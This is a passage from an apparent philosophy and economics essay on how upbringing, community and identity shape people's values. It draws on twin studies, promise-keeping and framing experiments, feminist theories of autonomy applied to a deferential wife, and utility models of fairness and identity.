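If the correlations are 0.40 and 0.25, A is twice the difference between them, or 0.30. That leaves 0.10 for C and 0.60 for E, which includes the effects of a twin's own friends, teachers and illnesses, as well as any errors in measuring her values.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. It sorted the values into four groups: self-transcendence (concern for others), self-enhancement (success and power), openness to change, and conservation (tradition, conformity and security). In most of the studies, and for most of the values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins, which points to a genetic contribution. Each twin's individual environment usually accounted for the largest share of the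 differences in people's values, and the shared home for the smallest.

A study of young children gives an idea of the numbers. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, gave a picture-based questionnaire to 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel and estimated these shares:

| | Genes | Shared home | Individual environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 29% | 0% | 71% |
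| Self-enhancement | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Conservation | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Openness to change | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The zeros may not be exact, because 174 pairs are too few to distinguish a small effect of the home from none. But German researchers reached a similar conclusion after studying 399 pairs of twins aged seven to eleven and many of their parents. They found that children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, and saw no sign that parents had any further influence.

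These estimates depend on the assumption that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they are, some of the effect of their surroundings is counted as genetic. The opposite error occurs when people marry partners with similar values, because this makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and inflates the share of variation attributed to the home.

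Comparing parents with children raises a further problem. The blog post *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that culture can pass from parent to child in a pattern that looks just like genetic inheritance. Researchers then need data on adopted or fostered children to separate the two. This threatens the German finding about parents more than the basic comparison between identical and fraternal twins, because both kinds of twins would absorb their parents' culture.

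### What the twin results can refute

The results count strongly against the idea that parents instil their own values in all their children. A father who makes his twins sit through the same sermons every week does not seem to make them much more alike in piety than their genes would. The results also count against treating the resemblance between prosocial mothers and their children as proof that upbringing caused it.

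Twin studies are less damaging to Dewey's account of childhood. If one twin cries a lot and the other is placid, their mother may treat them differently, and they may grow up wanting different things. A twin study counts these later differences as genetic if the difference in temperament was inborn, and as effects of each twin's individual environment if it was not. Either way, it does not count them as effects of the shared home, even though the mother's responses helped produce them.

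The twin results don't conflict with the mentoring experiment. A twin study estimates how much existing differences between homes matter in a population where few children have mentors. It doesn't predict what would happen if every child had one. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries grew much taller over the twentieth century as they ate better and had fewer childhood diseases.

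Twin studies cannot measure the effect of anything that everyone in the sample shares. Suppose that every officer in a regiment in 1820 accepts the code of honour, but some are much quicker than others to issue a challenge. Inherited temper might explain all of that difference, in which case a twin study would correctly put the heritability of eagerness to duel at 100 per cent. Yet none of these men could have wanted to fight a duel without the code, and British officers stopped duelling within a few decades, far too soon for their genes to have changed.

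A shared language, school system or religion can strongly affect everyone's values without adding to the differences between people, which are all that a twin study can help explain. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, found that boys and girls in 271 pairs of German twins differed in how much they cared about benevolence, achievement and power. If all the girls faced the same expectations, comparing identical with fraternal twin girls would not show whether those expectations caused the differences between girls and boys.

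The findings therefore bear on a causal claim about parents but don't test Taylor's constitutive claim about language, since all the twins had learned to talk.

### Keeping one's word to a stranger

On the second question, the best-studied commitment is a promise. In experiments, people often keep promises they could profit by breaking. But they might keep them because they hate to disappoint someone, a motive Sen would call sympathy. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the other person's expectations.

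The experiment involved 192 students at the University of Jena, who came to a laboratory in six groups of 32. They played eight rounds at computer terminals and never met the same partner twice. In each round, two students exchanged short messages. The computer then picked one of them to decide between keeping €14, with nothing for the partner, and taking €10, with a five in six chance of €12 for the partner. Most students had promised to make the generous choice if picked.

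Before the decision, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. Each decider knew whether this had happened and could read the messages that the new partner had received. The new partner did not know about the switch, so he still expected what his first partner had led him to expect. If deciders dislike disappointing people, they should be as generous to a new partner who received a promise from someone else as to a partner they made a promise to themselves. If they care about keeping their own word, they should be more generous to the partner they made the promise to.

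The table shows how often they made the generous choice.

| | Same partner | New partner, promised by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had made a promise were generous 19 percentage points more often to the person they had promised than to a stranger, although they thought both expected about the same. Someone else's promise had no detectable effect on them. Concern for the partner's income can't explain the difference, because each partner stood to gain the same amount. Fondness developed through friendly messages probably doesn't explain it either, because deciders who had exchanged messages without promising were no more generous to their own partners than to strangers. However, there were only 75 such decisions, and the students who made them may have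 been unusual.

The experiment supports much of Sen's argument. When other researchers changed the chance of a switch from one half to a quarter or three quarters, they again found that people kept their own promises regardless of expectations. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) complicates the result. It kept the partners together and varied the expectations instead. In the study, 280 students in Los Angeles sent a message, often a promise, before learning how likely they were to be able to pay their partner. The chance was either five in six or one in six, and the partner knew which. Students who had promised, and turned out to be able to pay, gave an average of $7.08 when the partner had good reason to expect money and $6.48 when he had little. Among those who had not promised, the difference was not statistically significant. So expectations matter a little, at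 least when a person has raised them with a promise.

A replication in Rome with 226 students found the opposite of Vanberg's result. Only the person who might later have to be generous could send a message. Those who had made promises were generous to their own partners 74 per cent of the time and to strangers who had received a promise from someone else 70 per cent of the time, a negligible difference. They were generous to strangers who had received no promise 59 per cent of the time. This is what one would expect if people mainly dislike disappointing others.

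The researchers in Rome suggest a plausible reason for the conflict. In Jena, both students sent messages and either might have ended up deciding, so they could agree "I will if you will". A one-sided assurance may bind people less. In another experiment, some promises never reached the other person, and there was no sign that people kept their word simply to be consistent with themselves. If these results hold up, the Jena students were honouring a commitment to each other, much like the fishermen's agreement about the nursery ground.

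Part of the motive is also a wish to look good. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), students in England could promise to split £12 equally rather than take £10 and leave their partner with nothing. They had to finish a counting task before choosing, and if they ran out of time, the computer chose at random. In one version they had five minutes, which was ample, so a selfish outcome was almost certainly deliberate. In the other, the computer could cut them off at any moment, so a student who broke her promise could let her partner blame the computer.

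Of those who had promised, 24 per cent broke their word without the excuse and 51 per cent with it. About a third of the promise-keeping therefore seems to have depended on being seen. But 49 per cent of the promisers still kept their word when their partners could not have known if they had broken it. Probably few of them would have been generous anyway, since only 19 per cent of students made the generous choice when they had the same excuse but no chance to exchange promises. The author also found that students did not dawdle over the task in the hope of being cut off.

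The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, and promises between anonymous students over a few pounds may not resemble a promise to a dying parent. Still, many people seem to keep costly promises even when they have no reputation to protect with the person they promised.

A defender of the self-interested chooser could still reply that the students may have kept their word to avoid feeling guilty. Vanberg anticipates this reply and points out that it is compatible with his findings, which concern whether guilt comes from breaking a promise or merely from causing disappointment. He finds that it comes from breaking the promise. By Sen's definition, a student who kept her word to avoid guilt acted from commitment only if she would have kept it even when she expected to feel worse for doing so. The experimenters measured money and beliefs, but not how the students expected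 to feel.

### The same game under two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. They called it the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but kept the payoffs the same. The name had a large effect on whether students cooperated, while predictions by people who knew them were useless. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, also showed a strong effect of the name.

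Later studies give reason for caution about concluding that people have no settled preference between cooperating and cheating, and that a word can supply one. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on how a game's name affects cooperation. In the 2004 study, which had 48 players, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" label. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested 448 people in 2012 and found a difference of 18.5 points, and a 2020 study of 204 people found one of 10.7 points. Several of the others found no clear effect, and a few found slightly less cooperation under the friendlier name.

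The 2023 paper adds an experiment in which 188 participants in Zurich decided how much to pay into a common pot. The game's name made no clear difference when they decided once. Over ten rounds, they contributed more when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game". In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), where some players moved first and others followed, contributions were higher under the name "Wall Street".

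Ellingsen's group also tested how the name works. If "Community" makes people want to cooperate, it should affect even a second player who already knows the first player's move. But the effect disappeared when players moved in turn. The group concluded that the name changes what players expect of each other rather than what they want. The study of leaders and followers supports this, because the label made no difference once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs.

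This evidence counts against the idea that a label can make two strangers think as a team. If the label had led second movers to think of themselves and their partners as "we", they should have been more willing to repay cooperation, but they weren't. The evidence fits better with Sugden's requirement of assurance, because a friendly name might give players some confidence in each other. But a self-interested player who already knows what her partner has done still earns more by cheating, whatever the game is called, so the label can't explain why anyone in her position cooperates.

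The game's name can change players' expectations only because they already know what communities and stock markets are like. The Orma named the game themselves, after *harambee*, a practice they already knew.

### Claims that no experiment could test

If the German mentors had taught the children to drive hard bargains with strangers, and the lesson had lasted just as long, the result would have been equally good evidence that the company people keep forms their values. To call one outcome an improvement and the other a corruption, we need a view about what is worth caring about, and we can't get that from the size of an effect. For the same reason, showing that a community's values are widespread, inherited or useful for winning money in games could not confirm the justificatory claim.

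Empirical studies cannot settle the constitutive claims, for a different reason. An experiment can show whether soldiers who learn the phrase "moral courage" behave differently afterwards. Their behaviour does not show whether someone could judge an act cowardly without any idea of courage, because that depends on what the judgment consists in. Similarly, a survey can count how many people think they would be the same person without their religion. The replies would not settle Sandel's claim that some attachments really do make up the self, because people may be wrong about whether their own do.

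Frankfurt's volitional necessity is hard to test by experiment, even with unlimited funds. If a man refuses £1,000 and then £1 million to denounce his faith, the experimenter learns only that these sums were not enough. He may be unable to bring himself to do it, or he might do it for more money. She would also need to know whether he is glad to be unable, and for that she has to rely largely on what he tells her.

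Sen and Pettit can both accept that 73 per cent of the Jena students kept their word to the person they had promised. They disagree about how to explain such behaviour, and further trials with more promises and more switched partners would not show whether the students had made keeping their word a goal or were following a rule.

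## When social formation does harm

The mentors in the German experiment made children more generous, but parents can also teach a daughter that her own wishes hardly count. In 1973, the American philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and considers her own friendships unimportant by comparison. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, quotes Hill's remark that she is "quite glad, and proud, to serve her husband". We can call her Margaret and suppose that her parents raised her to live like this.

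Margaret is clearly not a self-interested chooser. She is happy, but Hill stipulates that she does not serve her husband in order to be happy. She comes close to acting on goals that are not her own, which Sen thought possible and Pettit did not. Frankfurt, who thought a person's history hardly matters, would have to say that she is doing what she really wants. So the critics of the chooser model need to explain what, if anything, is wrong with her life.

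In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) admits that if a submissive housewife sacrifices only her own interests, other people seem to have no right to complain. He answers that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights, because she either doesn't know she has them or values them too little. He restates this answer in a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*. A woman who knew she was her husband's equal and still moved to a new city for him might not be servile.

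Hill also suggests that people have a duty to themselves to avoid servility. It seems harsh to accuse Margaret of neglecting a duty that her parents hid from her. But we can agree that she is wrong about her own standing while blaming the people who taught her.

### Sour grapes

Adaptive preferences form when people come to want less because their circumstances are bad or unjust. In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster explained them with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* notes that for Elster the change is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. A fox who tasted the grapes and found them sour would also stop wanting them, but because he had learned how they taste.

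Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, Margaret may never have wanted what she lacks. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more interested in people like her, whose preferences come from a lifetime of getting used to their circumstances. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the beatings were painful and bad, but that women had to put up with them.

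In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey from an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally worse off. The widows may have expected so little that they did not count weakness as illness, or they may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. In either case, an official who relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers instead of the widows.

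Economists who measure welfare by the share of a person's preferences that are satisfied will make the same mistake. Suppose that Margaret's sister Joan, at twenty, wants to train as a nurse, live near her friends, have a say over money and see her husband content. She gets only the last of these, so her score is 25 per cent. By forty, she has stopped wanting the other three, and her score is 100 per cent, though nothing about her life has improved. Margaret, who never wanted them, has scored 100 per cent all along. If a neighbour persuades Joan that she could still train as a nurse, and she wants to again but no college will take her, her score falls to 50 per cent. A government that aimed for high scores would therefore have a reason to discourage such persuasion.

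Economists might reply that we should count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned clearly. That could help Joan, but the philosopher Susan Babbitt doubts that it would help someone like Margaret. Margaret could know all the facts, vividly imagine every alternative and still choose to defer to her husband, because she sees her place as below his. Babbitt thinks Margaret would need something more like a conversion. Sen and Nussbaum recommend looking instead at what people are able to do and be, for example whether a woman can earn a living, travel or refuse sex.

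### People who bargain

Deprivation shapes people's preferences, but this doesn't show that deprived people can't judge their own interests. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that they often judge them better than outsiders do. She uses Uma Narayan's example of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in seclusion and veil themselves in public. These women know that seclusion limits their education and movement. But they also depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women are visibly pure, so a reformer who closed the shrine would leave them poorer.

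Khader also invents a lawyer called Lydia, a woman of colour who straightens her hair, watches her weight and takes care never to seem aggressive. This gets her better cases and promotions. Stopping would harm her career, but continuing may help keep up the expectation that women like her should look and behave this way. Khader points out that calling this Lydia's best option does not imply that any of her options are acceptable.

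Now suppose Margaret's neighbour Ellen defers to her husband in the same ways, but because a divorce would leave her penniless. Nobody could tell the two women apart by what they buy, whom they invite or where they move. If Ellen came into money, she would probably start to argue or leave, while Margaret would keep deferring. Garnett thinks most real women in unequal relationships are more like Ellen, but sets cases like hers aside because the oppression lies in her options, not her values. Anyone who wants to help a deferential wife has to find out whether she defers because of her options or her values.

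### Who belonged to the family, and on what terms

Margaret's parents could have said that they were only passing on what it means to be a wife in their family and their church. Sandel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that people think of themselves "as members of this family or community or nation or people". The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected in "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989) that communitarians start from such groups without asking who was subordinate in them. Families and nations have often given women much of the work but little authority, and have also treated outsiders badly.

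Friedman agreed with the communitarians that relationships form the self, but she thought they moved too easily from this to respecting the moral claims that existing communities make on their members. Nell, for example, might say "we" when she talks about the harbour where her family has fished for four generations. If her grandmother mended the nets for forty years and never owned a share in the boat, belonging to that "we" meant something different for her grandmother than for the men. The political theorist Elizabeth Frazer made a related complaint that politicians and campaigners often use the word "community" to justify hierarchies and to make disagreement look illegitimate.

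MacIntyre partly answers this problem, because he thinks a living tradition is an argument and people may rebel against the identities they inherit. But a family can argue for generations about what a good marriage is without letting the wives speak. A communitarian who relies on argument to correct a tradition therefore has to ask who takes part in the argument.

Friedman preferred to start from communities that people choose, such as friendships and political movements. She thought cities were valuable because people at odds with their families can find others like themselves there. Such communities would have helped a daughter who already suspected that something was wrong, but they do less for Margaret, who chose her husband and might well choose friends who admire her devotion to him.

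### Would she reject it if she knew how she came by it?

Feminist philosophers were at first suspicious of autonomy, or self-government, because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody. Many later tried to rescue the idea with accounts of relational autonomy, which hold that people develop the ability to govern themselves through their relations with others. Few people would deny this causal claim. Some theorists add the constitutive claim that certain relations or social conditions are part of what self-government is.

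John Christman makes only the causal claim. In his early work, he held that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. He later asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or reacting against it emotionally.

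Suppose Margaret remembers her father praising her whenever she let her brother have the last slice of cake, and sending her to her room whenever she argued. If the memory makes her feel cheated, her deference is not autonomous, even if she had never thought about it before. If she feels grateful to her father, Christman has to count her deference as autonomous, provided nothing is distorting her reflection.

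A person seems more likely to be grateful for her upbringing, since it also formed the standards by which she now judges it. The philosopher Paul Benson raised this objection with the example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has learned to measure her worth by it. She probably would not have resisted learning this even if she had seen it happening.

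Christman could reply that such an upbringing distorts reflection. But Garnett points out that people can acquire deferential values through the same education and socialization that gives them their other basic values. If we call Margaret's gratitude distorted but her sister's gratitude for piano lessons sound, we are probably judging what each learned rather than how she learned it.

Christman's approach handles the fox's case better, since the fox might be embarrassed to learn why he stopped wanting grapes. It also guards against calling people's values inauthentic just because those values are unusual.

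### Can she answer for it?

Andrea Westlund is less interested in where Margaret's values came from than in how Margaret responds when somebody challenges them. On her view, a person governs herself if she is disposed to hold herself answerable to people with other points of view for her commitments. Westlund says in her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* that she has never been strongly tempted by the idea that self-government depends on a "true" self. She therefore doesn't have to decide whether the real Margaret is the one who defers.

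A friend asks Margaret why she gave up her choir to move, and she says that her husband wanted to go. If the friend asks why that settled it and Margaret can only repeat that he wanted to, or suggest asking him, she is not answering for herself, and on Westlund's account she lacks autonomy. Westlund expects the deferential wife to behave this way. If Margaret instead argues that a household needs one head, listens to her friend's objections and tries to meet them, she meets Westlund's condition for autonomy, whether or not she persuades her friend or changes her own mind. Westlund applies the same condition to two imaginary fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and only the one who is prepared to respond to criticism of it meets the condition.

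The philosopher Natalie Stoljar thinks this makes autonomy too easy to achieve, because people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive outlook often defend it with confidence. Margaret's parents, for example, could have taught her to defer and also sent her to a debating society. This is a weakness, though perhaps an acceptable one. A woman who listens to objections may one day meet one she can't answer, so her friend has some way to persuade her.

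Benson came to think that, to be autonomous, a person must also regard herself as competent and worthy to answer for what she does. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her outbursts as signs of mental illness. She trusts him and the medical profession, so she comes to doubt her own judgment. She can still reason well and has seemingly good grounds for accepting his diagnosis, but she no longer feels entitled to speak for herself. Benson concludes that she has lost her autonomy.

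Benson's verdict on Margaret depends on what she is proud of. If she is proud of her service but thinks she has no business holding an opinion about where to live, she lacks autonomy. But she may think she is well able to answer for her conduct by the standards of a good wife, the only standards she thinks apply to her. She then seems to count as autonomous, even though the self-worth this requires comes from the standards that subordinate her. Benson could insist on a fuller sense of worth, but he would then be telling people how they must value themselves to count as autonomous. He already accepts a little of this, and argues that Westlund can't avoid it either, because holding oneself answerable means applying some expectation to oneself.

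### Does she control anything?

For Marina Oshana, a person is autonomous only if she has real power over the important matters in her life, so it hardly matters what Margaret thinks of herself. Oshana says that the deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." On her account, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to jail can be autonomous, because for the moment nobody is directing him.

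Oshana can also explain why two submissive housewives with the same psychology might differ in autonomy, if one could leave and the other could not. She applies this to a woman under the Taliban who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and needs a man's permission to travel. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous, even if she accepts her situation. Westlund thinks she might be. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines their disagreement.

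Oshana's verdict on Margaret is clear if her husband controls the money and she has no means of leaving. It is less clear if Margaret has savings and a profession and could overrule him if she wanted to, because she then has the power Oshana requires but never uses it. Oshana can reply that a power Margaret would never think of using gives her no practical control, but then the verdict depends on Margaret's psychology after all.

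The more serious problem is that demanding conditions for autonomy may license paternalism, in which others overrule a person for her own good. People usually object that paternalism violates her autonomy, but this objection is much weaker if Margaret has little autonomy because her circumstances are bad. Khader adds that women like Margaret would have less claim to run their own lives than the men who dominate them, who have all the options they need. Oshana accepts part of this, writing that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a person's autonomy.

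Other defenders of such conditions have tried to avoid this conclusion. Stoljar says women need the freedom to act against oppressive norms, so others should offer them options without forcing them to take any. Khader replies that compulsion is sometimes the best way to provide an option. Compulsory vaccination is the surest way to give people the chance to avoid rubella, and the philosopher Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants so that nobody can expect women to have them.

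Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions: having the opportunities to direct one's life, having the skills to do so, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. She hopes that reformers can use this division to see which one a woman lacks and supply it without overriding her will. Khader asks how much each dimension should count. Suppose officials close the church where Margaret learned her idea of marriage and offer her a college place she does not want. If opportunities and self-direction are parts of one good, the officials can claim that the college place makes up for the loss. Mackenzie could give self-direction priority, but Khader thinks this would treat self-direction as the core of autonomy and the rest as something else.

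Oshana's supporters can fairly say that it isn't disrespectful to notice that someone has no control over her life, and that the natural remedy is to give her money and legal rights, not orders. But we can recommend the same remedy by saying that Margaret lacks opportunities, without saying that she lacks autonomy. Khader's argument favours this description because it lets us still recognise what Margaret would lose if somebody else decided for her. The argument does not count against Westlund's account, which Khader exempts because it does not require social conditions to be just.

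### A free choice of a less free life

Garnett thinks the dispute has lasted because both of the usual approaches fail. The first treats autonomy as rule by the true self, but an upbringing can make deference part of anyone's true self, so Margaret may be autonomous. On the second, Margaret lacks autonomy because her values are false, but this requires an explanation of what having true values has to do with governing oneself, since both can be good without being the same thing.

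He proposes that deference undermines autonomy because it is a way of being ruled by another person. A person defers, in his sense, when she treats someone's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. Margaret buys grey curtains because her husband wants grey, and she would have bought green ones just as readily if he had wanted green. Ana also gives weight to what her aunt in hospital wants, but because she cares about her aunt's wellbeing, and she would refuse to smuggle in cigarettes.

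On this view, Margaret's choice of her marriage can be fully autonomous even if the life she has chosen contains less autonomy than it might. In the same way, a man can freely hand over his car keys and then be unable to drive home. Garnett's distinction explains why Christman and Oshana can both seem right about Margaret, since Christman is asking about her commitment to deferring and Oshana is asking about the life that results. It also allows Margaret's friends to criticize that life without claiming that she never really chose it.

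The verdict on Margaret would also apply to a monk who has promised to obey his abbot. He could accept that he has given up authorship of much of his life and say that he never wanted it. Garnett describes the loss as partial, but it counts against either life only if directing one's own life is good even for people who do not care about doing so. Liberals generally think it is. Hill's complaint about Margaret does not depend on that claim, and it would not apply to a monk who obeys his abbot while knowing that they are equals.

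### Sen on belonging to several groups

Margaret is a wife, but she is also a sister, an alto, a churchgoer and a voter. Sen argued in his 1998 Oxford lecture, *Reason before Identity*, that everybody belongs to many groups at once and has to decide how much each should matter. He thought communitarians were wrong to treat identity as something that people only discover. A man may discover that his grandparents were Jewish, but he still has to decide how much that should matter beside his politics, profession and friendships.

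Sen thought people could choose their identities, but only within limits. He compared the choice to shopping, where a buyer has a limited budget but still has to decide what to spend it on. He accepted that a person's culture influences how she reasons, but denied that it completely determines her conclusions.

In *Identity and Violence* (2006), Sen explained why he thought this was urgent. In 1944, when he was a boy in Dhaka, a Muslim labourer called Kader Mia came into the Sen family's garden, bleeding after Hindu rioters had stabbed him. Mia said his wife had begged him not to go into a hostile area, but he had gone to look for work because his family had nothing to eat. He died in hospital. His killers saw him only as a Muslim, but Sen notes that most of the victims on both sides were poor labourers with a good deal in common.

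A communitarian can reply that nobody can weigh her affiliations without relying on something she already cares about. Margaret would need a reason of this kind to decide that being a sister should count for more. Taylor would add that if she could set the weights however she liked, they would have no authority over her, just as Sartre's pupil could not give his mother a claim on him by choosing to. The importance of some ties also seems to be settled from the start. A father, for example, doesn't first learn that a child is his and then consider how much this should matter.

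Sen can accept most of this. He wanted people to have reasons for the weights they give, and Margaret can use what she has learned in one group to question another. Her church may teach that all souls are equal before God, and she may have found in the choir that others rely on her judgment. Sandel also allows that people can reflect on their attachments, so he and Sen disagree mainly about whether to call the result a discovery or a decision.

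That distinction has practical consequences for Margaret. If she thinks she has discovered that she is a wife before anything else, she has little reason to inquire further. The question stays open if she thinks she must decide how much being a wife counts. But she must also think the question is hers to answer, and a woman whose parents raised her to defer may ask her husband to answer it.

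## Whether a utility function can contain social motives

Economists can reply to the cases of Margaret, the duelling officer and the students who kept their promises that if people care about a husband's wishes, their honour or their word, these concerns can be added to the utility function. Economists can then still assume that everyone chooses what they rank highest. The function only puts numbers on a ranking, so the mathematics does not restrict it to money or comfort.

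This reply is weak if economists add a social motive only after seeing what somebody did, because they can explain any choice by supposing the person wanted to make it. It is much stronger if they write down a formula first and then check its predictions, as economists have done for fairness, identity and the way parents pass on values.

### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

Some economists prefer to leave preferences alone and add detail to the rest of the model. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) complained that economists who explain a difference in behaviour by a difference in taste have stopped looking for an explanation. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. On this view, people behave differently because they face different prices and have different incomes and skills.

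Their example of a music lover, whose skill grows as she listens, shows how this works. She has always wanted musical appreciation, M, and other things, Z:

U = U(M, Z), where M depends on t and S

Here t is the time she spends listening and S is her skill. As S grows, she needs less time to produce the same appreciation, so she consumes more of it, just as she would buy more fish if fish became cheaper. With heroin, by contrast, each dose means that she needs more heroin to produce the same euphoria later. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, but should reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods a lot.

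They admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. The thesis explains music better than honour. An economist could say that the officer of 1820 and a Quaker both want esteem, which the officer gets by fighting and the Quaker by refusing to fight. But this reduces the difference between the two men's values to what each must do to earn esteem, and the theory doesn't explain why a regiment and a Quaker meeting esteem such different conduct.

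### Disliking an unequal share

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, did change the preferences. They assumed that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are the ones with less. If player 1 gets x₁ and player 2 gets x₂, player 1's utility is

U₁ = x₁ − α max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first penalty applies when she is behind and the second when she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. They exclude a β of 1 because someone with that value would throw away a pound just to reduce her lead over another person by a pound.

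Suppose two people play the ultimatum game with £10, and the responder has an α of 0.75. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing and her utility is 0.

| Offer | Her utility if she accepts | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5 | Rejects |
| £3 | 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0 | Doesn't mind which |
| £4 | 4 − 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 | Accepts |

In general, she rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 0.3 here and always less than one half. Each pound the proposer gives away reduces his lead by two pounds, so he offers an equal split if his β is above one half. If his β is below one half and he knows her α, he offers £3.

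The same formula explains why people seem ruthless in markets. In one experiment, nine players competed to offer a share of a sum to a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where researchers ran it, the responder was getting practically everything within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this will happen however much the players dislike inequality. A bidder who holds back can't make the outcome fairer, because somebody else will win. So we can't infer from hard bargaining in a market that the people in it are selfish.

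The formula also fits the two fishermen. If Will keeps their agreement, Tom gets 3 by keeping it too. If Tom breaks it, he earns 5 and Will earns nothing, which is worth 5 − 5β to Tom, so a β of 0.4 is enough for him to keep it. If Will breaks the agreement, Tom will break it too, because otherwise he would earn nothing and also be behind Will. Under Edgeworth's formula, if Tom were sympathetic enough to keep the agreement when Will kept it, he would also keep it when Will broke it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula probably describes most people better.

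However, two experimental findings do not fit the formula. A responder with these preferences always accepts half or more, but the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected such offers. The students in Jena also kept promises to their own partners more often than they honoured other people's promises to strangers. The money at stake, x₁ and x₂, was the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same utility.

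An economist could add terms to the utility function for being indebted to a giver and for breaking a promise. Both would be sensible, but she would know to add them only because she had learned what gifts mean to the Gnau and what promises mean to students.

Fehr and Schmidt also have to assume whom people compare themselves with. They assume that people compare themselves with the other players and take an equal split as the reference point, which is reasonable in a laboratory where strangers arrive as equals. Outside the laboratory, they say, the reference point comes from complicated social comparisons. Margaret may compare her share with other wives' shares instead of her husband's, and the formula will then show no unfairness in her marriage.

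### The cost of not behaving like an officer

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, put social categories into the function itself:

U = U(a, a′, I), where I = I(a, a′; c, ε, P)

Here a is what a person does, a′ is what others do, and I is her identity, or self-image. Her identity depends on the categories she and other people belong to (c), how well her characteristics match the ideal for her category (ε), and the prescriptions for how its members should behave (P). A woman may therefore lose utility by doing a "man's job", and her male colleagues may lose some because she does it.

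Akerlof and Kranton illustrate this with people who think of themselves as Greens and expect Greens to do one activity and avoid another. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that an officer dislikes duelling. Refusing a challenge gives him 10 units of utility and fighting gives him 0, but if he refuses he also loses 4 in self-respect. His refusal lowers a fellow officer's utility by 5, because the regiment no longer seems to that officer a company of brave men. The fellow officer can regain the 5 by shunning the man who refused, but doing so lowers his own utility by 3 and the other man's by 8.

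He will shun him, since 3 is less than 5. The reluctant officer can foresee that refusing would leave him with 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, so he fights. If the colonel fined officers more than 2 for shunning, the threat would no longer be credible and the reluctant officer would refuse, even though nobody's idea of honour had changed. This model improves on the fairness formula, which cannot represent a regiment's code.

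Akerlof and Kranton offer uneven evidence for their account of motives. They telephoned 70 households and described a carpenter who baits his firm's first female carpenter. Of those who answered, 84 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine when a woman did the same job. But these were guesses about an imaginary man, and just as many thought he was afraid that he and his friends could no longer joke around.

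Akerlof and Kranton describe the loss of identity as anxiety, which people act to avoid. Suppose an army doctor offers the officer a pill that will stop him feeling ashamed. If he fights only to avoid the shame, he should take the pill and refuse the duel. But if he thinks refusing is cowardly, he will expect it to be just as cowardly after the pill, and may think that taking the pill is cowardly too. Suppose instead that someone convinces him that refusing takes moral courage. In the model, the pill and the argument have the same effect, since each reduces the identity loss from 4 to 0. But only the argument changes his judgment that refusing is cowardly, and Taylor calls this kind of judgment strong evaluation.

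The blog post *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) makes a related objection. It agrees that identities and norms affect what people do, but denies that adding "utilities" for them to a larger function adequately explains how. Economists can reply that the variable *I* needn't stand for a feeling, and Akerlof and Kranton do say that people may be unaware of their motives. But then the 4 measures only how much it would take to make the officer refuse, not why it would take that much.

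### How parents pass on a trait

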